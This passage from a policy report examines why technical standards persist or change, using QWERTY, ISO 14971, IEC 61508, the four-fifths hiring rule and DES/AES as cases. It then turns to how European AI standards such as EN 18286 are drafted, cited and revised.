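| S-agent | *a*ˢ + *s* × *n*ᴬ | *b*ˢ + *s* × *n*ᴮ |

Here *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, *r* and *s* are the gains from each earlier adopter, and the other letters stand for what each technology is worth to each kind of person at the start. An R-agent gives up A when B pays at least as well, which happens when

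*n*ᴮ − *n*ᴬ ≥ (*a*ᴿ − *b*ᴿ) / *r*.

Suppose an R-agent's preference for A is worth 2 and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. The tipping lead is then 2 / 0.1 = 20 adopters, the point at which B's extra users exactly offset the R-agent's preference. If indifferent agents go with the majority, everyone chooses B from then on, and its lead keeps growing. Likewise, with the same numbers, S-agents will choose A once it is 20 adopters ahead.

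Until one side gets that far ahead, the lead changes as if by coin toss, going up by one when an R-agent arrives and down by one when an S-agent does. It is certain to reach 20 in one direction eventually, after an average of 20² = 400 adopters. Someone who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one.

The odds depend on how large a lead each side needs. If B must lead by *D*ᴿ to win over the R-agents and A must lead by *D*ˢ to win over the S-agents, A wins with probability *D*ᴿ / (*D*ᴿ + *D*ˢ). If the S-agents' preference for B is worth only 1, A needs a lead of 10 and B still needs 20, so A wins two times out of three. Otherwise the market settles on B, although people would be better off overall with A.

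A small incentive no longer helps once B is far ahead. When B has 100 more users than A, an R-agent, who prefers A, gains 10 from B's extra users and gives up a preference worth 2. A government would therefore have to pay more than 8 for the R-agent to choose A, and the required payment rises with every new adopter of B.

The result depends on the gains continuing. Arthur found that if they level off, both technologies can survive. He assumed at first that people ignore what later adopters will do, but in the 1989 paper he added that expectations can make lock-in worse. An R-agent who thinks B will win may choose B long before its lead reaches 20.

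### QWERTY, excess inertia and the critics

The theory's most famous example comes from the economic historian Paul David. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the standard keyboard back to the 1870s, when Christopher Sholes arranged the letters so that the typing bars of his machine would jam less often. Later machines did not have this problem, but by then typists had learned the layout by touch. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. David accepted reports that the Dvorak layout of the 1930s was considerably faster.

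An employer in this story might want to change but fear being the only one who does. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed this fear in 1985 and called the result "excess inertia". Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both keep an old standard and 12 if both move to a new one. A company that moves alone earns 6, and the one left behind earns 8. If *p* is the chance that the other company moves, then moving earns an average of 12*p* + 6(1 − *p*) and staying earns an average of 8*p* + 10(1 − *p*). Moving earns more than staying only if *p* is above one half, so the companies may both keep the old standard even though both would gain from the new one.

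The problem disappears if each company knows the other's preferences and one can go first, because the first company knows the other will follow. Standards committees should help, since members can tell each other what they want, but Farrell and Saloner also found that talking can make excess inertia worse when the companies' interests differ.

In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's evidence. They found signs that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his layout, had been involved in the US Navy trial that favoured it. In a 1956 government study, typists retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice.

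Their wider objection is that "lock-in" covers very different situations. Keeping an old keyboard is sensible if retraining would cost more than it gains. If people discover years later that another layout would have been better, the outcome is regrettable, but nobody made a mistake. A market has failed only if people could have known about the better choice and made it at a reasonable cost. In *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in *Reason* magazine, they accepted that the past influences the future and disputed only the stronger claim that it traps people in choices that are no longer appropriate.

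Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post about the dispute by Jane Takes On History, quotes a 2009 laboratory study in which participants never got stuck with the worse of two products. The researchers, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". However, laboratory participants have no staff to retrain, so the study probably understates the cost of switching.

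QWERTY is therefore weak evidence of harmful lock-in, although the critics do not refute Arthur's mathematics. They set a useful test, which is that anyone who complains about an old standard should be able to name a better alternative and show that it is worth the cost of changing.

### From products to definitions

*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. A shared definition of risk is valuable for the same reason. An auditor who has learned it can check many companies' files, and a company can send the same file to all its customers.

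Arthur's coin tosses apply less well to definitions. Companies may choose one by one whether to follow a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, but a committee votes on a definition once, for everybody. An authority can also order everyone to change at the same time. Arthur used the side of the road as an example of lock-in, because no driver can usefully switch alone, but Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967, after years of preparation. A definition should be easier to replace than a road network because the text costs almost nothing to change, though changing everything that refers to it is expensive.

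Bad definitions are also harder to replace than bad products, for two reasons. The owner of a better keyboard can advertise it or sell it cheaply at first, but nobody earns much from promoting a better definition of "robustness". And users usually notice when a product is bad, whereas people who apply a definition that leaves out some kind of harm may never measure that harm, so the definition will appear to work when they check their records.

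Arthur thought that in many real cases the first choice was sound and the world changed afterwards. He mentioned the narrow gauge of British railways and the programming language FORTRAN. There were also good reasons for most of the following standards.

### ISO 14971 and the cost of making devices safer

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, dates from 2000. It leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The 2007 edition included guidance on reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that lets a manufacturer weigh the benefit of a safety measure against its cost. EU law at the time, however, required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

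Suppose a second alarm on an infusion pump would prevent one serious injury every ten years and cost the manufacturer €2 million. Under the first principle, the manufacturer could argue that the cost is out of proportion to the benefit, but under the second it would have to fit the alarm.

By the time European authorities pressed their objections to ISO 14971's approach to acceptable risk, standards for electrical medical equipment, medical software and usability all relied on its process. Regulators outside Europe, including the US Food and Drug Administration, also recognised the standard. Rewriting the approach for Europe would have given manufacturers two processes to follow for the same device.

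The European edition of 2012 therefore kept every requirement of the 2007 text but added annexes listing seven points on which a manufacturer could follow the standard and still fall short of the law. According to two of these points, the law left no room for economic considerations and required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible, even those they considered negligible.

This was honest but hard to apply. Taken literally, "as far as possible" sets no limit, since a manufacturer can always add another alarm. In 2014 the notified bodies, the organisations that check medical devices for the EU market, published a joint interpretation so that they would at least ask manufacturers for the same things.

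EU lawmakers settled part of the conflict in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. They kept the requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" but added that doing so must not worsen the balance between the device's benefits and its risks. The pump's manufacturer can leave out the second alarm if false alarms would teach nurses to ignore both, but the regulation does not mention cost as a reason to omit it. ISO's 2019 edition lists the EU formula as one policy a manufacturer can adopt, alongside "as low as reasonably practicable". The Commission cited the European version under the new regulation in May 2022, ten years after the annexes exposed the conflict.

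The international text kept the manufacturer's discretion, and Europe restricted it outside that text. The Annex Z that the Commission requires in every AI standard could work the same way. It can stop a standard from overriding the law, but it doesn't improve the standard itself.

### IEC 61508 and artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The standard, which first appeared in 1998, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, a SIL 1 system may fail at most one in ten times it is needed, and each higher level divides that limit by ten.

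The standard's tables rate software techniques for each level. They make no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1, and rate it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. An engineer can still use the technique, but has to justify the decision and agree it with the assessor. The entry is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because it covers only AI that predicts or corrects faults. The accompanying description mentions rules derived from a system's specification, which sounds much more like the expert systems of the 1980s than a neural network.

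Still, the caution suits neural networks quite well. To be 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than one in *N* demands, engineers need about 3*N* realistic tests without a failure, or about 300 for SIL 2 and 30,000 for SIL 4. If a single test fails, they must start again with a larger number. With conventional software, engineers can also read the code and trace each line to a requirement, but they can't do this with the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

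IEC 61508 became the basis for standards covering chemical plants, machinery, railways and cars. Companies certified components to it, and engineers took exams in it. The first edition contained the advice on AI, and the second repeated it in 2010, shortly before neural networks began to improve rapidly. The advice was still in the standard in January 2024.

That month SC 42 published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on using AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technologies into three groups: those that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, those that also need additional methods to fill the gaps, and those that engineers cannot yet assess either way. It also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that only runs in the same machine. A technical report sets no requirements, so an assessor who preferred the old table could keep using it.

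Manufacturers could avoid the problem more simply by keeping AI out of the safety function. In a factory, a neural network can plan a robot's movements while a light curtain and a conventional circuit stop the robot whenever someone comes too close. Nobody then has to argue about the table, which is probably why the advice caused so little trouble for so long.

It works less well when the safety function itself depends on perception. A light curtain can detect that something has crossed a line, but a car that must brake for a child and not for a plastic bag has to tell them apart. The car industry got its own document on AI and safety, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, the old advice was not obviously a mistake, because most machines had a cheap alternative, and where there was none, experts wrote new guidance alongside the old text.

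### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted common guidelines on how employers select staff. The guidelines include a rule of thumb for detecting "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest rate for any group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can still defend the selection method by showing that it predicts performance in the job.

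The number has no deep basis. It came from a panel of experts that California convened in the early 1970s. According to Dan Biddle, who has written a book on the subject, the panel chose 80% as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%.

Suppose two employers use the hiring software from the earlier examples. All the figures are again invented.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
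|---|---|---|
| Men who apply | 200 | 20,000 |
| Men invited | 60 (30%) | 6,000 (30%) |
| Women who apply | 100 | 10,000 |
| Women invited | 21 (21%) | 2,460 (24.6%) |
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.246 / 0.30 = 0.82 |
| Result under the rule | Adverse impact | No adverse impact |
| Chance of so large a gap if sex made no difference | About 10% | Practically zero |
| Interviews women lost compared with the men's rate | 9 | 540 |

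The rule flags the small employer, whose result could easily be bad luck, and clears the large one, whose software almost certainly treats women differently. The 1978 guidelines address both problems by warning against relying on small numbers and saying that a smaller gap can also count when it is statistically and practically significant. But unlike the ratio, which is a single division, these provisions require judgement.

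Lawyers, personnel departments and industrial psychologists adopted the 0.8 ratio, although judges often preferred tests of statistical significance. When companies began to sell automated hiring tools in the 2010s, engineers needed a definition of fairness that a program could check, and the ratio was already available. The vendor pymetrics built its tests around it and published some of the code. In 2022, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues complained that computer scientists had treated one step of a legal inquiry as the whole of discrimination law.

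Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual audit. The audit must report each group's "impact ratio", which is the same division as in 1978, but the city did not set 0.8 or any other number as the pass mark. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so the rejection of Carla, the applicant with a long career break in the robustness example, would show up only if the software's treatment of such breaks lowered the rate for women as a whole.

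Political opposition has not removed the ratio either. The EEOC explained in May 2023 how the rule applied to AI, then took that guidance off its website in January 2025 after the change of administration. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. But New York's law and the software that vendors had already written do not depend on federal enforcement.

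A better replacement is also hard to find. Significance tests correct the errors in the table, but with millions of applicants they would flag even a gap of a tenth of a percentage point. Most statisticians would consider the ratio together with the significance test and the number of people affected, which again takes judgement.

### DES and AES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 to protect unclassified data. DES scrambles a message with a secret 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that year that this was too few. They estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key within a day.

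Banks built DES into cash machines and payment networks, and the government renewed the standard several times. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It could try every possible key in nine days, and it found the key in a public contest in 56 hours. Anyone could check that key by using it to decrypt the contest message.

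The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had begun looking for a successor in 1997. It asked cryptographers around the world for proposals, received 15 that met its conditions, and had them attacked in public for about two years before choosing a Belgian design, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. AES keys have at least 128 bits, and the 1998 machine would need more than 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key.

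Even then the change took time. Banks could apply DES three times with different keys, a method called Triple DES that reused much of their equipment. NIST withdrew plain DES in 2005 and ended approval of Triple DES for encrypting new data after 2023. AES has held up well. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack, found with an AI model, on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. The attack did not affect any system in use.

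### The elliptic curves

NIST's elliptic curves lasted longer, though people had doubts about them too. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a mathematical curve to let two computers agree on a secret or check a digital signature. In 2000 NIST standardised a set of curves, including P-256 and P-384. The constants that define each curve come partly from a long number called a "seed". The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, had supplied the seeds without explanation (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

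The curves stayed in use despite the suspicion. They went into the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website, and they secure much of the web, according to Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who offered a bounty in 2023 for the origin of the seeds. A rival design, Curve25519, had no unexplained constants and also became popular, but software can support several curves at once, so adopting it did not require dropping P-256.

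In October 2026, an Anthropic team using Claude solved the puzzle of where the seeds came from. Someone had generated them with an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and explained why it rules out the planted weakness that critics had described. Planting that weakness would have required about 10²¹ seeds to choose from, or 70 bits of freedom. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that each produced, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits. Valsorda now prefers the NIST curves to Curve25519.

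Less than seven weeks later, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move immediately to "post-quantum" cryptography, which uses different mathematics. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they don't depend on how anyone chose the seeds.

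The companies did not name the algorithms. The NSA told operators to look for every curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. From this, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and the list might have looked the same without a new attack. Both agree that operators should speed up the move.

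They can do so because NIST began preparing replacements long before anyone knew of these weaknesses. The NSA recommended elliptic curves in 2005, but in 2015 it advised against spending much on them because of the threat from future quantum computers, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. Earlier in 2026, the US government moved the deadline for federal agencies to switch from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching their own systems by mid-2027, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

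Digital signatures will be harder to replace than the methods that protect a connection. Two computers can protect a connection with an old and a new method together, and the NSA now permits this despite its earlier objections. But Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only when the last vulnerable method is gone. As long as a browser accepts old signatures, an attacker who can forge one can impersonate a website, even if the real website has switched to new ones.

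### What separated the standards that changed

DES is the only standard here that disappeared completely. Outsiders could demonstrate that it had failed, a tested successor existed, and a public body could withdraw DES. Each of the other cases lacked at least one of these conditions.

| Standard | Failure others could check | Ready replacement | Authority that could force a change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
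| DES | Yes, a machine found the key | AES | NIST | Replaced |
| NIST curves before December 2026 | No, only suspicion | Curve25519 | NIST | Stayed in use |
| NIST curves since December 2026 | In part, because the attack is secret | Post-quantum standards | US government, for its own systems | Replacement speeding up |
| ISO 14971 | Yes, a conflict with the text of the law | A clearer legal formula from 2017 | EU lawmakers, within the EU | Adapted for Europe |
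| IEC 61508 on AI | No, the problem was missing guidance | Partial, from 2024 | The IEC committee | Advice kept, with new guidance beside it |
| Four-fifths rule | Yes, with statistics | None that is as simple | Federal agencies, but not over city law | Survived in software audits |

Being able to use the old and new options together made each change easier and safer, but it also removed the pressure to finish. Triple DES kept the old cipher in service for two decades after AES arrived, and the light curtain let engineers leave the table in IEC 61508 unchanged. The changes that went furthest had a date after which the old option was no longer accepted.

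Starting early seems to have mattered as much as authority. NIST began its search for AES before the 1998 machine existed, and it finished the first post-quantum standards two years before the labs announced their discoveries. The medical device sector had no agreed wording in 2012, and the EU took five years to write it and another five to cite a standard under it.

These few well-known cases cannot prove a general rule, and people remember standards that caused disputes better than those that committees quietly corrected. But the cases fit Liebowitz and Margolis's view better than a simple lock-in story, because most of the old choices survived where the benefit of changing was small or uncertain. The four-fifths rule fits least well. Its errors were known from the start, and the 1978 guidelines describe how to avoid them, but only the part that a computer could calculate came into wide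 use.

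## What keeps an early AI standard in place, and what can change it

EN 18286 is only a few months old, so few companies can have built much around it yet. But some of the wording in it and in the drafts that will follow it is much older, because the experts on JTC 21 copied many of their definitions from existing documents. Later standards, laws and audits may well copy JTC 21's definitions in turn.

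### Copied definitions

The May 2026 draft of the risk management standard, prEN 18228, lists a source for nearly every term it defines. Of the 33 definitions in CEN-CENELEC's free sample, 13 come from the AI Act, 16 come from older standards and guides, and four have no listed source. The table shows which standards and guides the 16 come from.

| Source | Subject | Terms taken |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1:2022 | Software testing | Testing, test plan and four related terms |
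| ISO 9000:2015 | Quality management | Objective evidence, procedure, process, top management, verification |
| ISO/IEC Guide 63:2019 | Medical devices | Risk management |
| EN ISO 14971:2019 | Medical devices | Risk management file |
| ISO/IEC Guide 2:2004 | Standardisation in general | State of the art |
| ISO 26000:2010 | Social responsibility | International norms of behaviour |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288:2015 | Systems engineering | Life cycle |

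Copying definitions from existing standards saves work, and an auditor who already knows what "verification" means in ISO 9000 does not have to learn a new meaning. Most of the copied definitions, such as that of "procedure", are also unlikely to harm anyone.

"State of the art" matters more, because it affects how soon a provider has to use new research methods. The draft takes the definition from Guide 2 and adds a note. Part of the note closely follows one in ISO 14971 that refers to good practice in "technology and medicine", but JTC 21 left out medicine.

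A copied definition also stays the same when its source changes. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, in the iTeh Standards catalogue, took its definition of "life cycle" from the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288. Seven months later, prEN 18228 took its definition from the 2015 edition. The two definitions differ by one word, but the same working group was responsible for both drafts, and the Commission had asked for a common set of terms.

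References between standards can go out of date even faster. The EN 18286 draft refers readers to Annex F of prEN 18228 for more on fundamental rights, but by May 2026 prEN 18228 had no Annex F, and the material was in Annex C. JTC 21 may have corrected the reference before publication. Still, even changing a text's layout takes more work when more documents refer to it.

At least eleven definitions in the EN 18286 draft come from a template that ISO uses for all its management system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because of its concept of risk, but EN 18286, the European replacement, still shares much of its basic vocabulary.

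### From Geneva to Europe

Most international standards reach Europe through two agreements. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, either ISO or CEN can lead a project, and both can then vote on the same text in parallel. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 allows the same for IEC and CENELEC, and Europeans normally offer a new electrical project to IEC before they start their own. About a third of CEN's standards and three quarters of CENELEC's are identical to international ones.

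SC 42's draft on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is also a European draft. According to adamleonsmith's newsletter, it had reached consensus by autumn 2025 and a ballot was due within weeks. A European expert who dislikes a definition in a shared draft has to persuade committee members from China, Japan and the United States to change it, or persuade the other Europeans to give up the shared version.

In its request, the European Commission told JTC 21 to build on international terminology as much as possible, as long as it is compatible with the Act. This condition limits this route more for some terms than for others. The Act defines "risk", and a standard may not contradict that definition. The Act does not define "robustness", so JTC 21's definition only has to be consistent with the lawmakers' intent and objectives, which is much harder to check. The international definition of robustness is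 therefore more likely to be adopted in Europe than that of risk was.

World trade law also favours international standards. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Peru won a case against the EU on this ground in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while the international food standard allowed names such as "Pacific sardines" for others.

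A similar case about AI would be harder to win. Article 2.4 covers mandatory rules, but harmonised standards are voluntary. A code of practice in the same agreement gives standards bodies a matching duty, but lets them depart from an international standard that offers too little protection. The EU could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 offers too little because it lets an organisation weigh harm to people against its own aims. It is also unclear how far the agreement, which covers goods, applies to software. The trade rules probably have more influence in committee meetings, where any expert can ask why Europe needs its own text.

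CEN members also adopt European standards as national standards, even in countries where the AI Act does not apply. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026), made EN 18286 a national standard on 3 August. The United Kingdom has no AI Act, but it adopted the same text because it belongs to CEN. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes the standard as suitable for AI providers in any sector. If the Commission withdrew its citation of EN 18286, the standard would stop giving a presumption of conformity in the EU, but BSI could still sell it in the UK.

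### Laws that refer to standards

Some US states refer to AI standards in their laws. Most of these laws name the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST published in 2023. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Montana requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a risk management policy that considers such frameworks. Colorado's legislature passed a similar defence in 2024 but postponed the law a year later. California requires developers of the most capable models to explain how they use national and international standards.

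These references make NIST's framework more useful to a company than it would be as plain advice, and a lawyer may advise following it even when engineers prefer something else. But they do not necessarily prevent the text from changing. Texas law refers to the most recent version, so NIST can change what counts as a defence there without a vote by the state legislature. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A state that refers to the latest version would have to accept such edits or amend its law.

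The EU refers to particular editions of standards. The Commission cited EN 18286:2026, and a revised edition will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too. This prevents a committee from quietly weakening the rules, but it also delays improvements.

### Auditors, certificates and software

While iTeh Standards' catalogue still listed EN 18286 as unpublished, its page for the standard already had a "Get Certified" section with sponsored entries for BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV. Besides certifying companies, BSI also sells the standard and represents the United Kingdom in CEN.

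Most providers of high-risk systems will not need a certificate, because the AI Act lets them assess themselves. The main exception in the hiring and law enforcement group is biometric identification, for which an outside body may have to check the quality management system. Customers may still ask for a certificate, as they often do for information security. Companies have been getting certified to ISO/IEC 42001 since 2024, and in 2025 ISO and IEC published a standard for its auditors. Software vendors sell checklists that follow the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. These companies and vendors can reuse much of this work for EN 18286, so they have a reason to want the next edition to keep the same structure.

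Suppose, with invented figures, that a better definition of harm takes each provider 15 working days of new procedures and training. If 40 providers follow the standard, the change takes 600 days of work, and if 4,000 do, it takes 60,000. The benefits grow too, because the definition protects people affected by 100 times as many providers. The change may therefore be just as worthwhile, but the providers know how much work it will take, while most of the people it would protect have never heard of the standard.

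Auditors do not always resist a new edition of a standard, since it brings in money from new courses and audits, but they do need time. After ISO and IEC published a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, in October 2022, certified organisations had three years to switch.

### Skipping the formal vote

The temporary faster procedure dates from October 2025, when the boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that JTC 21's AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. For six of the most delayed drafts, the boards also asked for a small drafting group of experts who were already active. The working groups would receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.

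CEN-CENELEC called the package "exceptional and temporary" and justified it by the urgent need for standards. It pointed out that every draft would still go to an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. The news service MLex described the decision in a headline as a "pause of consensus process" with "international fallout" (listed in the references of *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge, 2026).

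There are good reasons to object to skipping a formal vote and relying on a small drafting group. Members can use the vote to check whether the editors dealt with their comments, and without it they have to decide on a text before anyone has corrected it. The small group also gives more influence to people who already had time for the work.

EN 18286 did not qualify for the shortcut because its enquiry result was negative. The steps that the shortcut would have removed took 20 weeks, from the end of the enquiry on 22 January to the close of the members' formal approval on 11 June. That is not long compared with the years spent preparing the standard. JTC 21 still finished well before 31 January 2027, the publication date forecast in an older catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*.

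Those weeks mattered for the German consultation. DIN (2026) published the German edition of the draft on 20 February, four weeks after the European enquiry closed, and took comments until 20 April. JTC 21 could still have considered these comments before the members voted. If the enquiry had succeeded and JTC 21 had used the shortcut, the comments would have had to wait for the next edition.

The other AI standards may be different. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, which reduces the deadline pressure and weakens the case for the shortcut. However, nothing public suggests that CEN and CENELEC have withdrawn it.

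### How often standards change

ISO and CEN review each standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. They often confirm it, so new editions come less often than reviews.

| Standard | Editions up to 2022 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001, quality management | 1987, 1994, 2000, 2008, 2015 | 7 years |
| ISO/IEC 27001, information security | 2005, 2013, 2022 | 8.5 years |
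| ISO 31000, risk management | 2009, 2018 | 9 years |
| ISO 14971, medical device risk | 2000, 2007, 2019 | 9.5 years |
| IEC 61508, safety of electronic systems | 1998, 2010 | 12 years |

These are successful standards on fairly settled subjects. AI committees will probably work faster, and they will need to, because an AI standard from seven years ago would predate ChatGPT by three years.

JTC 21's promise to start on second editions immediately is therefore important, but revisions also take time. The project for EN 18286 was approved in October 2024, and the Commission cited the finished standard two years later. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the risk management standard at the end of March 2027. If the Commission also cites its second edition two years after work begins, that will be in spring 2029, about 16 months after the rules for hiring software start to apply. Revising a standard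 should be quicker than writing one, but JTC 21's experts will also have to finish the first editions of several others.

### Who can force a change

Public authorities can intervene without waiting for a new edition. The table shows the ways to block, correct or replace a European AI standard, and how far anyone had used them for AI by early December 2026.

| Route | Who can start it | How long it takes | Use for AI |
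|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out an incompatible international text | The Commission | Possible at any time during drafting | ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management |
| Refusing or restricting citation | The Commission | About three months from adoption to citation for EN 18286 | No finished standard refused |
| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | No fixed limit, and about a year and a half in one German case | No known case |
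| Common specifications | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Over five years after the law for some medical products | None |
| New edition | A national body, JTC 21 or the five-yearly review | About two years, judging by EN 18286 | JTC 21 has promised second editions |
| Amending the AI Act | The Commission proposes, and the Parliament and Council decide | Under eight months for the Digital Omnibus | New dates and a new ban |
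| Revising the EU's standardisation regulation | The same institutions | 10 to 16 months in the past | An evaluation in 2025 |

The Commission has the most direct control before it cites a standard, because a standard it refuses to cite has no legal effect. It sometimes refuses for reasons other than substance. The Commission once asked CEN to base some standards on ISO and IEC texts, and CEN prepared a European edition of ISO's standard on biobanks, which store biological samples. A legal act on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, records that the Commission did not cite this edition because it lacked an Annex Z, the table linking a standard to the law. CEN then revised the standard.

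For AI, officials try to prevent this by commenting on drafts early. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that attending meetings helps it catch problems that would otherwise lead to rejection or another round of revision. It said such cases were common when it relied on outside consultants. Commenting early is probably a better use of officials' time than refusing a standard late, but they make these comments in meetings that the public cannot follow.

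A late refusal would also be awkward for the Commission. If it rejects the risk management standard in mid-2027, companies will have only a few months to prepare without a presumption of conformity, and some will blame the Commission. As a compromise, it could cite the standard with a restriction, for example by excluding the clauses that let providers set their own limits for acceptable risk. A provider would then keep the presumption for the rest of its risk management but would have to defend its limits to the authorities.

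Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, conclude that the EU has several strong tactics for interfering in standard-setting, but warn that using them could damage the integrity and legitimacy of the European system. The Commission can also choose which standards body to ask. It left ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, out of the AI request. Companies vote directly in ETSI, while national bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC.

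### Objections and common specifications

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard. If the standard has already been cited, the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Nobody seems to have objected to EN 18286, which the Commission cited only in October.

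A formal objection has to show that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover, so it cannot succeed against a standard that fully matches a weak law. Researchers and campaign groups cannot bring an objection themselves and would have to persuade a government or a majority in the Parliament to do it.

Governments that object to a standard do not always get what they want either. In 2015, under similar rules for building products, Germany objected to several standards, including one for wood flooring, because they lacked methods for assessing emissions of dangerous substances. In January 2017, the Commission decided to keep the citation of the flooring standard with a restriction. This was not what Germany had asked for, so it went to court. It lost the case, and lost its appeal in 2020.

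The Commission can also write the technical rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or fail to address fundamental rights properly. There must also be no cited standard covering the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable time.

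CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, which already meets one of these conditions for most subjects. Whether a standard is still likely "within a reasonable period" is a matter of judgement. The Commission can point to a draft and a publication date for risk management, but for robustness it can point only to a project that began in August 2026 and has no public draft.

In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Its experience with medical devices suggests that adopting common specifications would not be quick. The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in April 2017, but the Commission did not adopt common specifications for products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, until December 2022.

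Article 41 also protects whichever standard comes first. Once the Commission has cited a standard that covers a requirement, it cannot write competing common specifications for that requirement unless it withdraws the citation. If it has already adopted common specifications and later cites a standard, it must repeal the parts of the specifications that overlap with the standard. The Commission can therefore use common specifications to fill a gap, but they are a poor way to replace an early standard that is merely outdated.

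### Changing the rules for standard-setting

Regulation 1025/2012 sets many of the rules for this process, including who can object to a standard and which stakeholder groups receive EU money. The Commission published an evaluation of it in June 2025 and had announced a revision for 2026. The Parliament and the Council would have to approve any new version. The 2012 text, as amended, was still in force in early December 2026.

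The EU has changed the regulation quickly before. In February 2022, after concerns about the influence of large foreign companies in ETSI, the Commission proposed that only national standards bodies should take the key decisions on standards it had requested. The amendment became law that December.

A broader revision could also require standards bodies to publish who employs their experts. The European Ombudsman could only encourage the Commission to pursue this. Such a rule would probably come too late for the first AI standards, but it could apply to the committees that write the second editions.

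## What the first rules for the most capable models say

None of the ten standards the Commission has requested applies to a company that only develops a large language model. Such a company can instead follow the July 2025 Code of Practice, which explicitly covers loss of control and misalignment.

### Why general-purpose models have separate rules

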